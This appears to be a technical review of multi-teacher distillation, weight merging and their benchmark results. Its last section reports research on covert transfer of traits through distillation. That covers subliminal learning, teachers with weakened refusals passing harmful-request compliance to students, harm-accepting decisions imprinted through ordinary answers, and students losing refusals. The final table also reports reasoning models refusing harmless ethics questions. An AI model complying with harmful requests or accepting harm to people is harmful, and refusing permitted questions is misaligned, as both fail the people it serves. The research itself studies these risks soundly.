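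In MiMo-V2-Flash, skills transferred unevenly from the teachers to the student. After distillation, the student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, usually by less than two points. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, its score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, although its best teacher scored 51.7. On creative writing, the best available teacher was the student's own starting checkpoint, and the student's score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

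### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

When a developer trains a model in stages, the checkpoint from each stage can later serve as a teacher. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final training stage that recovers lost skills by using the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own stage's training set.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar repair. Carefully ordering the reinforcement learning stages reduced forgetting, but scores in different categories still rose and fell. For each benchmark category, the developers used the checkpoint with the best validation score as the teacher. The teachers all came from the same SFT model and shared the student's vocabulary, so the student's text was not too different from their own.

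Li and colleagues found that distilling from an earlier checkpoint can also undo later progress, so it is important to pick the best checkpoint for each domain. If a coding stage slightly improved mathematics, using the checkpoint from before that stage as the mathematics teacher would tend to remove the improvement. The method therefore works best when each skill peaked at a known point and the prompts for that skill don't also cover others.

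A frozen copy of the student can also protect skills before they are lost. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how MiMo-V2.5 uses such a copy as an anchor on prompts where the other teachers would push the student into unfamiliar behaviour. This resembles the replay method of Marek and colleagues. The drop in creative writing in MiMo-V2-Flash suggests that including the starting checkpoint among the teachers doesn't guarantee that the student keeps all its skills.

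### Why developers train specialists separately

Developers train separate specialists partly for technical reasons. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that as the number of domains in one reinforcement learning run grows, each domain supplies only a few samples per batch, its signal weakens, and the domains become harder to balance. When training a specialist, developers can use every batch for its domain and choose response lengths and rewards to suit it. It also matters little if the specialist forgets other skills, because the student will learn those from other teachers.

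Separate training also suits the way large companies work. In a sequential pipeline, when one team changes the second stage, the teams responsible for later stages have to rerun theirs. With specialists, the coding team and the safety team can work at the same time, test their own models, and discard a failed run without affecting anyone else. *MOPD*, the conference paper on the method used for MiMo-V2-Flash, lists this parallel, independent development among the method's main practical benefits. Xiaomi also points out that developers can add a teacher without reorganising the rest of the pipeline.

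Training can then continue in cycles. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developers distilled the first group of specialists into the student, trained new specialists from the improved student, and distilled those too. New teachers that start from the current student stay close to it, which should help distillation, judging by Zhao and colleagues' results.

Adding teachers doesn't necessarily increase the computation needed during distillation. In Solar Open 2, each response goes to one teacher, so the scoring work depends on the number of responses, not the number of teachers. But the twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't fit in the processors' memory together. Upstage keeps copies of all twelve in ordinary memory, loads one at a time, and groups responses by teacher to reduce swaps. The developer also has to train all the specialists first and decide how much weight each domain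 gets.

SFT is a simpler way to combine specialists, and the developer of MAI-Thinking-1 used it instead of MOPD. The specialists don't need to stay loaded after they generate their responses, and the developer can filter those responses before training on them. Because SFT minimises forward KL, a student trained on two specialists' answers to the same prompts learns the weighted arithmetic mean of their distributions, where each specialist's weight is its share of the text. The student sometimes answers like one specialist and sometimes like the other, and doesn't particularly favour answers to which both assign only moderate probability.

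The disadvantage is exposure bias, which Upstage argues matters most for a student that has to work across every domain at once. Reflection used both methods for Beam. It first fine-tuned the student on both experts' SFT data and on responses the experts had generated, and found this step important for reaching the experts' level later. SFT alone did not recover both experts' performance, so Reflection used MOPD to close the remaining gap.

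## Multi-teacher distillation compared with joint training, imitation and weight merging

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) takes a lot of computation, because the student writes new responses throughout training. A developer can instead train one model on every domain with reinforcement learning, fine-tune the student on text the specialists wrote, or combine the specialists' weights arithmetically. Published results for these alternatives vary. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovers 98% of their gains in one study but only 11% in another.

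### The alternatives

Joint reinforcement learning pools prompts from all domains into one run and scores each response with the reward for its domain. Sequential reinforcement learning trains on one domain after another. Neither method needs separate specialist models. *MOPD-Router* calls them Mix-RL and Cascade RL, respectively.

In imitation, each specialist answers training prompts from its domain, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the student on the rest with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer generates these answers once and can reuse them in every later run.

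Weight merging requires specialists that share an architecture and a starting model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting model's weights and $\theta_d$ for those of specialist $d$, the specialist's task vector is the difference between them, and the merged model adds up scaled task vectors:

$$\tau_d=\theta_d-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_d c_d\,\tau_d.$$

Plain averaging of $K$ specialists sets every coefficient $c_d$ to $1/K$. In task arithmetic, the developer chooses the coefficients, which need not sum to 1. The TIES method handles specialists that change the same weight in opposite directions. It drops the smaller changes in each task vector. Then, for each weight, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction.

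Suppose three specialists change one weight by +0.06, −0.02 and +0.01. Averaging changes it by about +0.017, and task arithmetic with coefficients of 1 changes it by +0.05. If TIES drops the smallest change, the remaining two have a positive sum, so it also discards the negative one and changes the merged weight by +0.06.

### The recovery rate

Researchers usually report how much of the specialists' average gain the combined model keeps:

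$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar S-\bar S_0}{\bar S_{\text{spec}}-\bar S_0}.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the combined model's average score over all domains, $\bar S_0$ is the starting model's, and $\bar S_{\text{spec}}$ is the average of the specialists' scores, each in its own domain. In *Branch and Consolidate*, a study from the Chinese company Kuaishou, the starting model averaged 70.10, the six specialists 73.67 and the combined model 73.57. The recovery rate is 3.47/3.57, or 97%.

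Some papers instead compute a rate for each domain and average the rates, which can give very different results. For the same Kuaishou student, the average is 100%, because the student far exceeded one specialist that had gained only 2.3 points. For plain MOPD in the same study, the average is 6% instead of 30%, because the student lost 3.6 points in a domain where the specialist had gained only 1.7.

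### Xiaomi's case for distillation

The paper *MOPD*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University, compares the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the base model and used reinforcement learning to train specialists in three domains. The table shows the average benchmark score in each domain, and the last column shows the average recovery rate across the three domains.

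| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Averaged weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
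| Joint reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD had the highest overall score and the most even results, with recovery between 91% and 95% in every domain. Sequential training did worst on mathematics, which came second in the sequence. Its mathematics score fell during the software engineering stage.

MOPD's lead over joint training is only 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 points in the three domains. The software engineering benchmark has 500 problems and each model tried them once, so the 1.6-point lead there amounts to eight problems. MOPD reached its specialists' level in instruction following and software engineering with 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. However, MOPD's count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 responses per domain used earlier to train the specialists.

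The SFT baseline may also be weaker than it could be. The paper lists learning rates for the reinforcement learning runs but not for SFT, and doesn't mention removing the specialists' wrong answers.

### A comparison with tuned baselines

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that much of MOPD's reported advantage comes from tuning and other design choices rather than from the method itself. The team, at Apple and Duke University, ran experiments with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using eleven benchmarks and two groups of specialists. One group covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered agent tasks: household chores in a text simulator, online shopping, and database queries. Every specialist was trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the student's own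 checkpoint.

The comparison covers imitation, MOPD and two methods in between. The first, soft distillation, uses the specialists' text but trains the student on the specialist's full probabilities for each token. In the second, the student writes its own responses, but on agent tasks each response continues a recorded history from the specialist's run, so the student never acts in the live environment.

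The team tuned the learning rate separately for every method, model and group of specialists, trying up to five values each. For imitation on the 8-billion-parameter model, the learning rate changed the validation score by up to 11.3 points. The best rate for imitation was always 1.6 to 13 times the best rate for MOPD, so a shared rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

The table gives average recovery across the four models and the average change, in points, on benchmarks outside the specialists' domains. The last two columns give training time for the 8-billion-parameter model.

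| Method | Recovery, mixed skills | Recovery, agent tasks | Change on other tests | GPU-hours, mixed skills | GPU-hours, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 97% | 97% | −3.6 | 26 | 18 |
| Soft distillation | 98% | 96% | −4.0 | 52 | 26 |
| Student responses, recorded histories | 97% | 96% | −3.3 | 161 | 356 |
| MOPD | 97% | 97% | −2.5 | 383 | 416 |
| Best weight merge | 97% | 88% | −2.7 | – | – |
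| Joint reinforcement learning | 98% | 99% | −1.1 | – | – |

The four distillation methods recovered nearly the same amount, but MOPD took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as imitation on mixed skills and 23.1 times as many on agent tasks. These ratios exclude the GPU-hours used to generate the training text with the specialists, about 14 for mixed skills and 45 for agent tasks. Adding those hours to a single imitation run reduces the ratios to about 10 and 7. MOPD preserved other skills slightly better, though not for every model.

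Xie and colleagues also explain why imitation can work despite exposure bias. If $L$ is the KL divergence from the specialist to the student, summed over all the tokens of a response, then the two models' success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{L/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to 10 percentage points, but for a response of 1,000 tokens that is an average of only 0.00002 per token. The bound guarantees that a close enough copy succeeds nearly as often as the specialist, but the closeness it requires is too strict to explain the experimental results.

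Removing wrong answers mattered much more for imitation than for MOPD. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised imitation's recovery by 6.5 and 7.0 points in the two settings, compared with at most 1.6 points for MOPD. This makes sense because imitation copies the specialist's answers, including the wrong ones, while MOPD uses only the prompts from this dataset.

### Joint training and merging in the same study

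Joint reinforcement learning recovered 92% to 104% in all eight combinations of model and specialists. On the two largest models, it beat all four distillation methods. This is hard to reconcile with the see-saw effect that led Xiaomi to separate the domains, though three domains may be few enough to balance in one run.

A developer can use distillation first and then joint training. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) describes a recipe for models that handle images and text, in which MOPD with three teachers matches or beats joint training. The recipe then applies joint reinforcement learning to the distilled student, because learning from a reward isn't limited by what the teachers can teach.

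Xie and colleagues tried eleven merging methods. Merging takes minutes on a CPU, but finding good coefficients requires testing many candidates on GPUs. For the 8-billion-parameter model with mixed skills, equal averaging recovered 54% on validation data, while well-chosen coefficients recovered over 100%. A small change to one coefficient could also ruin the result. With the other two coefficients fixed at 0.7, raising the mathematics coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6 cut recovery on mathematics from 83% to −118%. Merging worked better on larger models and with specialists whose skills overlapped less.

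### Four published comparisons, repeated

Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons between SFT and on-policy distillation (OPD). One was the three-domain experiment by Gao and colleagues. In the other three, a single larger teacher trained a smaller student. For the new SFT runs, Xie and colleagues trained only on correct teacher responses and tuned the learning rate.

| Task | SFT, published | OPD, published | SFT, re-run | OPD, re-run |
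|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions (Gao and colleagues) | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| School mathematics | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| Household tasks | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

OPD stayed ahead in all four, but the largest gap fell from 34.3 points to 2.8. The SFT scores improved for different reasons. On household tasks, the score rose to 65.7 before any tuning, after the team trained the student on every action in an episode instead of only the last message. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the published SFT model had been trained on text from models other than the specialists. Switching to the specialists' correct answers added 7.0 points, while tuning the learning rate had added only 1.3.

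That makes the first row a slightly unfair test of the original paper, because Gao and colleagues had a separate baseline trained on filtered answers. Xie and colleagues also tuned three of the four re-runs on the same benchmarks on which they report results. They did this for both methods, so it probably affects the absolute scores more than the gaps between the methods.

### Specialists that have drifted from the student

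*Branch and Consolidate* (November 2026) argues that earlier studies mostly used specialists that stayed close to the student. Kuaishou trained its six specialists with large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which can change a model much more. The student has 35 billion parameters.

To measure the distance, the researchers take text written by the student and list the 32 most likely next tokens according to each model at every position. The overlap is the share of tokens that appear on both lists:

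$$o=\frac{|\text{Top}_{32}(\text{student})\cap\text{Top}_{32}(\text{teacher})|}{32}.$$

If 24 tokens appear on both lists, the overlap is 75%. A low value means that the teacher assigns high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the student. Initial overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception.

| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
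| Imitation (SFT on correct answers) | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| MOPD with balanced domains, after Gao and colleagues | 72.57 | 69.2% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

The recipe has a main stage, which recovers 91.3%, and a short refinement stage. The next table lists the parts of the main stage and the recovery rate with each one replaced or removed.

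| Part | What it does | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged start | Begins from the average of the student's and all specialists' weights | 71.4% |
| Selected prompts | Uses prompts that the specialist gets right and the starting student gets wrong | 77.4% |
| Error replay | Brings back prompts that the student still fails | 85.3% |
| Self teacher | Uses a frozen copy of the merged start as a teacher on prompts the original student could already solve | 60.8% |
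| Equal weights | Gives each teacher the same share of the loss, whatever its response length | 60.7% |
| Wider comparison | Compares the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, plus one category for the rest, instead of only the sampled token | 72.6% |

The drops add up to more than 91 points, so the parts depend on one another. The merged starting point recovers only 24% by itself, but it raises overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 points, which makes their feedback easier to learn from. The self teacher limits how far the student drifts from that starting point.

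A low distillation loss can be misleading. With random prompts, the student reached a lower loss and a higher overlap than with selected prompts, but recovered less. It probably already agreed with the specialists on most of the random prompts, so it had little left to learn.

After the main stage, the student still lagged in general reasoning. The researchers averaged the general-reasoning specialist's weights into the student's, which raised the overlap between the two models from 77% to 86% but lowered the student's overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist to 78%. Both specialists then served as teachers for ten more updates, while a frozen copy of the student served as the teacher for the other four domains. This refinement took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 550 for the main stage.

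These results call for some caution because the difference between 10.7% and 97.0% recovery is only 3.1 points of average score, the results table has no error margins, and four of the six skills are measured on private benchmarks.

### Merging during distillation

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged repeatedly instead of once in *No Pain, More Gain*. They trained five specialists from a shared Qwen3 4B model, three with SFT (medicine, law and tool use) and two with reinforcement learning (finance and instruction following). The student started from an equal merge of the specialists. After every 25 MOPD updates, they tested it on validation data and added 0.3 times the task vector of any specialist whose domain had recovered 60% or less.

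Averaged over domains, this method recovered 87%, compared with 43% for plain MOPD and 54% for MOPD from an equal merge. Tool use needed a correction all three times, so its coefficient rose from 0.2 to 1.1, while the finance coefficient stayed at 0.2. Adding the same total amounts before distillation reduced recovery to 79%, and adding them all afterwards reduced it to 23%.

The researchers also tried a short SFT stage before MOPD, which recovered 59%. On tool use, the student prepared with SFT started with a higher score than the student built from a scaled-up merge, but finished with a lower score. Specialists were also better at completing responses begun by merged students than those begun by other students, even when the merged students scored no higher. Single-teacher distillation shows the same pattern.

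### A layer-by-layer solution without training

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, calculate the merged weights directly. Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x$ by a matrix. For each layer, the method looks for a matrix that gives the same outputs as each specialist's layer on the inputs that specialist's layer receives. Minimising the squared error has an exact solution. If $\Delta_d$ is specialist $d$'s change to the layer and $G_d$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over its inputs, the merged change is

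$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_d \Delta_d G_d\Big)\Big(\sum_d G_d\Big)^{-1}.$$

For a single weight, $G_d$ is the average squared input. Suppose a mathematics specialist changes the weight by +0.06 and has an average squared input of 9, while a coding specialist changes it by −0.02 and has an average squared input of 1. The merged change is $(0.06\times9-0.02\times1)/10=0.052$, which is closer to the mathematics specialist's change because its inputs are larger. Task arithmetic with coefficients of 1 would give 0.04.

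To collect the inputs, each specialist generates answers to 256 training problems and then processes the correct ones once. This takes a few GPU-hours per specialist. A model merged from two Olmo 3 7B specialists kept about 94% of the gain in both mathematics and code.

Removing answers that got stuck repeating themselves was essential on the hardest problems. These answers were few, but they ran to the length limit and so made up a large share of the tokens. When they were included, the merged model did no better than task arithmetic on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. Removing them let it match the mathematics specialist when both used the same number format. On easier benchmarks, task arithmetic did about as well as the new method. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the new method with trained MOPD, so it's unclear how much accuracy a developer would give up by merging instead.

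### Does distance explain the disagreement?

The specialists' distance from the student could explain why Xie and colleagues found that all methods performed about equally, while Kuaishou found large differences. Reinforcement learning had changed each weight in the Olmo specialists by only about one step of the 16-bit format that stores them. Xie's specialists were also all trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Kuaishou's had also had extensive SFT.

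Kuaishou's second experiment is the best test. It used the same public setup as Kim and colleagues and included specialists at different distances. The table gives a separate recovery rate for each domain. Offline distillation means applying the MOPD loss to the specialists' unfiltered text.

| Specialist | Training | Initial overlap | Offline distillation | Plain MOPD | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
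| Finance | Reinforcement learning | 84% | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Instruction following | Reinforcement learning | 77% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Tool use | SFT | 69% | 51% | 77% | 104% |
| Law | SFT | 69% | −2% | 18% | 84% |
| Medicine | SFT | 66% | −45% | −21% | 70% |

Both simpler methods worked well for the two closest specialists and much worse for the other three. But those three were also the ones trained with SFT, so the difference may come from what they learned rather than from their distance.

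Other experiments show that a greater distance between teacher and student harms MOPD. When Xiaomi's researchers replaced their mathematics specialist with a larger model from outside, the initial KL divergence rose from about 0.04 to 0.19 per token, and the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65% to 52%. With a loss that compared 64 tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. Xie and colleagues found that replacing 1.7-billion-parameter specialists with 8-billion-parameter ones lowered MOPD's recovery in a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 97% to 77% on mixed skills and 73% on agent tasks.

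But imitation from those larger specialists still recovered 92% and 99%, so distance alone can't explain why imitation did so badly at Kuaishou. Imitation did lower scores on other tests by 9 and 15 points, compared with 2 and 3 for MOPD.

Some of the disagreement arises because the recovery rate is measured relative to the specialists' improvement. Kuaishou's specialists had improved by an average of 3.6 points, so losing one point lowers recovery by 28 percentage points. On the agent tasks, the specialists for Xie's largest model had improved by about 47 points on validation data. Kuaishou's 3.1-point gap between imitation and the full recipe would lower recovery there by only about 7 percentage points.

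The other major difference is tuning. Kuaishou ran every trained baseline for 174 updates at the learning rate of its own recipe, $10^{-6}$. Xie and colleagues found that imitation worked best at rates 2 to 20 times as high, and they trained their largest model on mixed skills for 1,920 updates, though with smaller batches. Kuaishou's imitation baseline may therefore have had too little training. That can't be the whole explanation, because training changed the model noticeably, lowering its score on agentic tasks by 2.2 points.

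Even plain MOPD gives different results in different implementations. On the public setup with five specialists, the scores from Kim and colleagues give a recovery rate of 39%, while Kuaishou's version reached 71%. Almost all of the difference came from tool use, where Kim and colleagues' version succeeded on 8% of tasks and Kuaishou's on 53%. Kim and colleagues used only the sampled token at each position, whereas Kuaishou compared the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, which may account for much of the gap.

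Distance therefore explains well why plain MOPD fails, but it doesn't show whether MOPD or imitation is better. That comparison would require tuning each method separately on same-sized specialists that start far from the student, which none of these studies did. For specialists that have had only reinforcement learning, imitation and merging take little enough compute to try first.

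## Values and safety habits that pass from teacher to student

Most comparisons of distillation methods measure skills such as mathematics and coding. But a student can also pick up its teacher's preferences or readiness to accept harm from text unrelated to either, and it can lose its own safety habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. Most students in the experiments behind these findings had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and researchers often trained only a small set of added weights.

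### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. In the setup that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues short sequences of numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that contain nothing but numbers. A student that starts from the same model trains on these answers without the system prompt. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. In the five-path study of survey opinions, by contrast, the training data stated the opinions outright.

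Skills can also pass to a student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. A copy of the original model became better at counting letters after training on those answers.

The usual explanation relies on the shared starting point. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step $\delta$. Take any unrelated input, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs for that input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

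$$\Delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Since $\delta$ was a step down the gradient of the trait's loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar one-step derivation.

Suppose a model has two weights and the trait is a 0.1 increase in the first. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With $\eta=0.5$, the student's weights change by (0.05, 0.1), which gives it half of the trait. In a student with different starting weights, the output might instead fall by 1 for each unit of the first weight and rise by 2 for each unit of the second. Training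 that student to raise its output by 0.1 would then lower the first weight, moving the student away from the trait.

The argument covers only one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps and learn from numbers sampled from the teacher. It gives the direction of the change but not its size. It does not apply to a student with different starting weights, so it does not rule out transfer in that case.

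### Transfer between different models

Neither Cloud and colleagues nor *Beyond Owls* found transfer through numbers between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more finely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small models that share some features but not others. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in probability among only the students that met this criterion.

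| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights therefore make transfer much stronger but aren't necessary. These models had between 160 million and 1 billion parameters. Two other papers support this conclusion. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) predicted mathematically that transfer would fail between toy networks with different starting weights, and it did, but the rule did not hold at larger scale. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal in number sequences transferred weakly between two Olmo 3 models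 from the same family, but not between models from different families.

It is less clear which feature of the numbers carries the preference. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers stopped the preference from transferring. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network, in which a small change to the data can correspond to an entirely different trait. But shuffling preserves how often each number occurs, and Tang and colleagues found that these frequencies alone preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models. In OLMo models they preserved 5% to 36%, so which feature matters seems to depend on the model.

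Preferences also passed to students during on-policy distillation. Transfer was strongest when the loss covered only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position. Several of the 2026 production recipes also compare only the most likely tokens, although their losses differ in detail and their models are far larger. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

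### Partial and full fine-tuning

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions each weight change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

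When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values also strengthened transfer, although developers often use them to limit side effects.

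The effect also occurs with full fine-tuning, though it took orders of magnitude more data than with a rank-2 adapter. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in a fully fine-tuned model of 160 million parameters. The LoRA results therefore probably exaggerate what a small full fine-tuning run would pass on, but are less informative about a large one.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a safety problem reaches the student. They weakened a teacher's refusals to varying degrees and trained copies of the original model on its answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts. The transfer ratio is

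$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's compliance}-\text{control student's compliance}}{\text{weakened teacher's compliance}-\text{original teacher's compliance}},$$

where compliance is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model fulfils. When the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of them, its student complied with 60%, against 6% for the control, so $\tau=0.61$. Llama 2 students barely changed until the teacher was badly damaged. With a teacher at 45% compliance the student was at 5%, and with one at 94% it was at 25%, a ratio of 0.25. Both models had 7 billion parameters, the students trained only LoRA adapters, and teacher and student were always the same model.

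### Imprinting

Traits may pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary English than through numbers. Feng and colleagues cite work in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered answers to everyday instructions. In later checks, readers could often spot traces of the preference in the text.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested this with the kind of data developers use for distillation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios that each end in a decision, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Neither version changed significantly in general ability or in how often it refused harmful requests. Both versions and the original model then served as teachers by answering science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen used only questions that every teacher could answer correctly, with one correct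 answer from each, and none of the data contained harmful requests or refusals.

They trained three smaller models on these answers and tested them on scenarios where an agent must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model avoided harm, for the teachers and the two students with the largest differences.

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
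|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on answers | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, trained on answers | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, on-policy distillation | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, on-policy distillation | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The students generally got better at the questions too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have noticed nothing. Refusal tests wouldn't have helped either, because they showed no consistent difference between students of different teachers. On-policy distillation gave smaller gaps than training on answers, but it used different questions, so the comparison is rough. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers and nearly vanished in Granite.

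Filtering for correct answers could not remove the shift because both teachers answered correctly. Tang and Yen therefore looked for the tokens at which the two teachers would have continued differently, about 2% of the text. Many were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", which counted only in certain places. Leaving these tokens out of the loss cut the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not produce a similar reduction. These few tokens therefore carry a large part of the signal, but far from all of it.

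Having another model rewrite the answers left a gap in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. After one model's rewrite, about two thirds of the words sampled from those positions still distinguished the teachers. The rewriter also became, in effect, a second teacher, passing on habits of its own. When Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers, a Qwen student trained on them avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training. When Granite rewrote them, the student avoided harm 18.6 points more often.

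Later DPO training on general safety preferences raised harm avoidance in every student, but some of the difference between teachers remained. For Qwen, harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 45.6% to 52.1% in the student of the original teacher. For Granite, the figures rose from 28.1% to 65.5% and from 44.7% to 72.5%. Calculated from these averages, the gap in log-odds between the two students shrank from 0.62 to 0.52 for Qwen and from 0.73 to 0.33 for Granite, whereas in theory an ideal DPO stage would leave it unchanged. Granite's student of the harm-accepting teacher ended well above where the other student had started, although it also became less willing to pursue its goal when no harm was at stake.

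Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the students much less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and compliance with harmful requests rose to 60% or more on one benchmark. The choice of teacher then made almost no difference, as one would expect if fine-tuning replaces what the students learned before. The example responses in the data probably taught compliance.

### Losing refusals through harmless distillation

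A student can lose its safety training even when its teacher is safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small assistants from larger ones on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. They formatted the training text either as a chat, with markers for each turn, or as plain text. All tests used the chat format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

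| Student | Benchmark | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The teachers would have refused most such requests, but the training data contained none for them to refuse. The chat format makes this problem worse, perhaps because training then changes the model's behaviour in the same setting where it used to refuse. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but their results also seem to depend on whether the teacher and student formats match. For Llama on HarmBench, the rate was 30% or 40% when the formats matched and 11% or 13%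 when they differed. All the students were LoRA adapters on models of 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Distilling a reasoning model changes other behaviors besides refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary assistants. Lower is better in every row of the table.

| Percentage | Ordinary assistant | Distillation | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
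|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 20.3 | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 | 82.7 | 15.8 |

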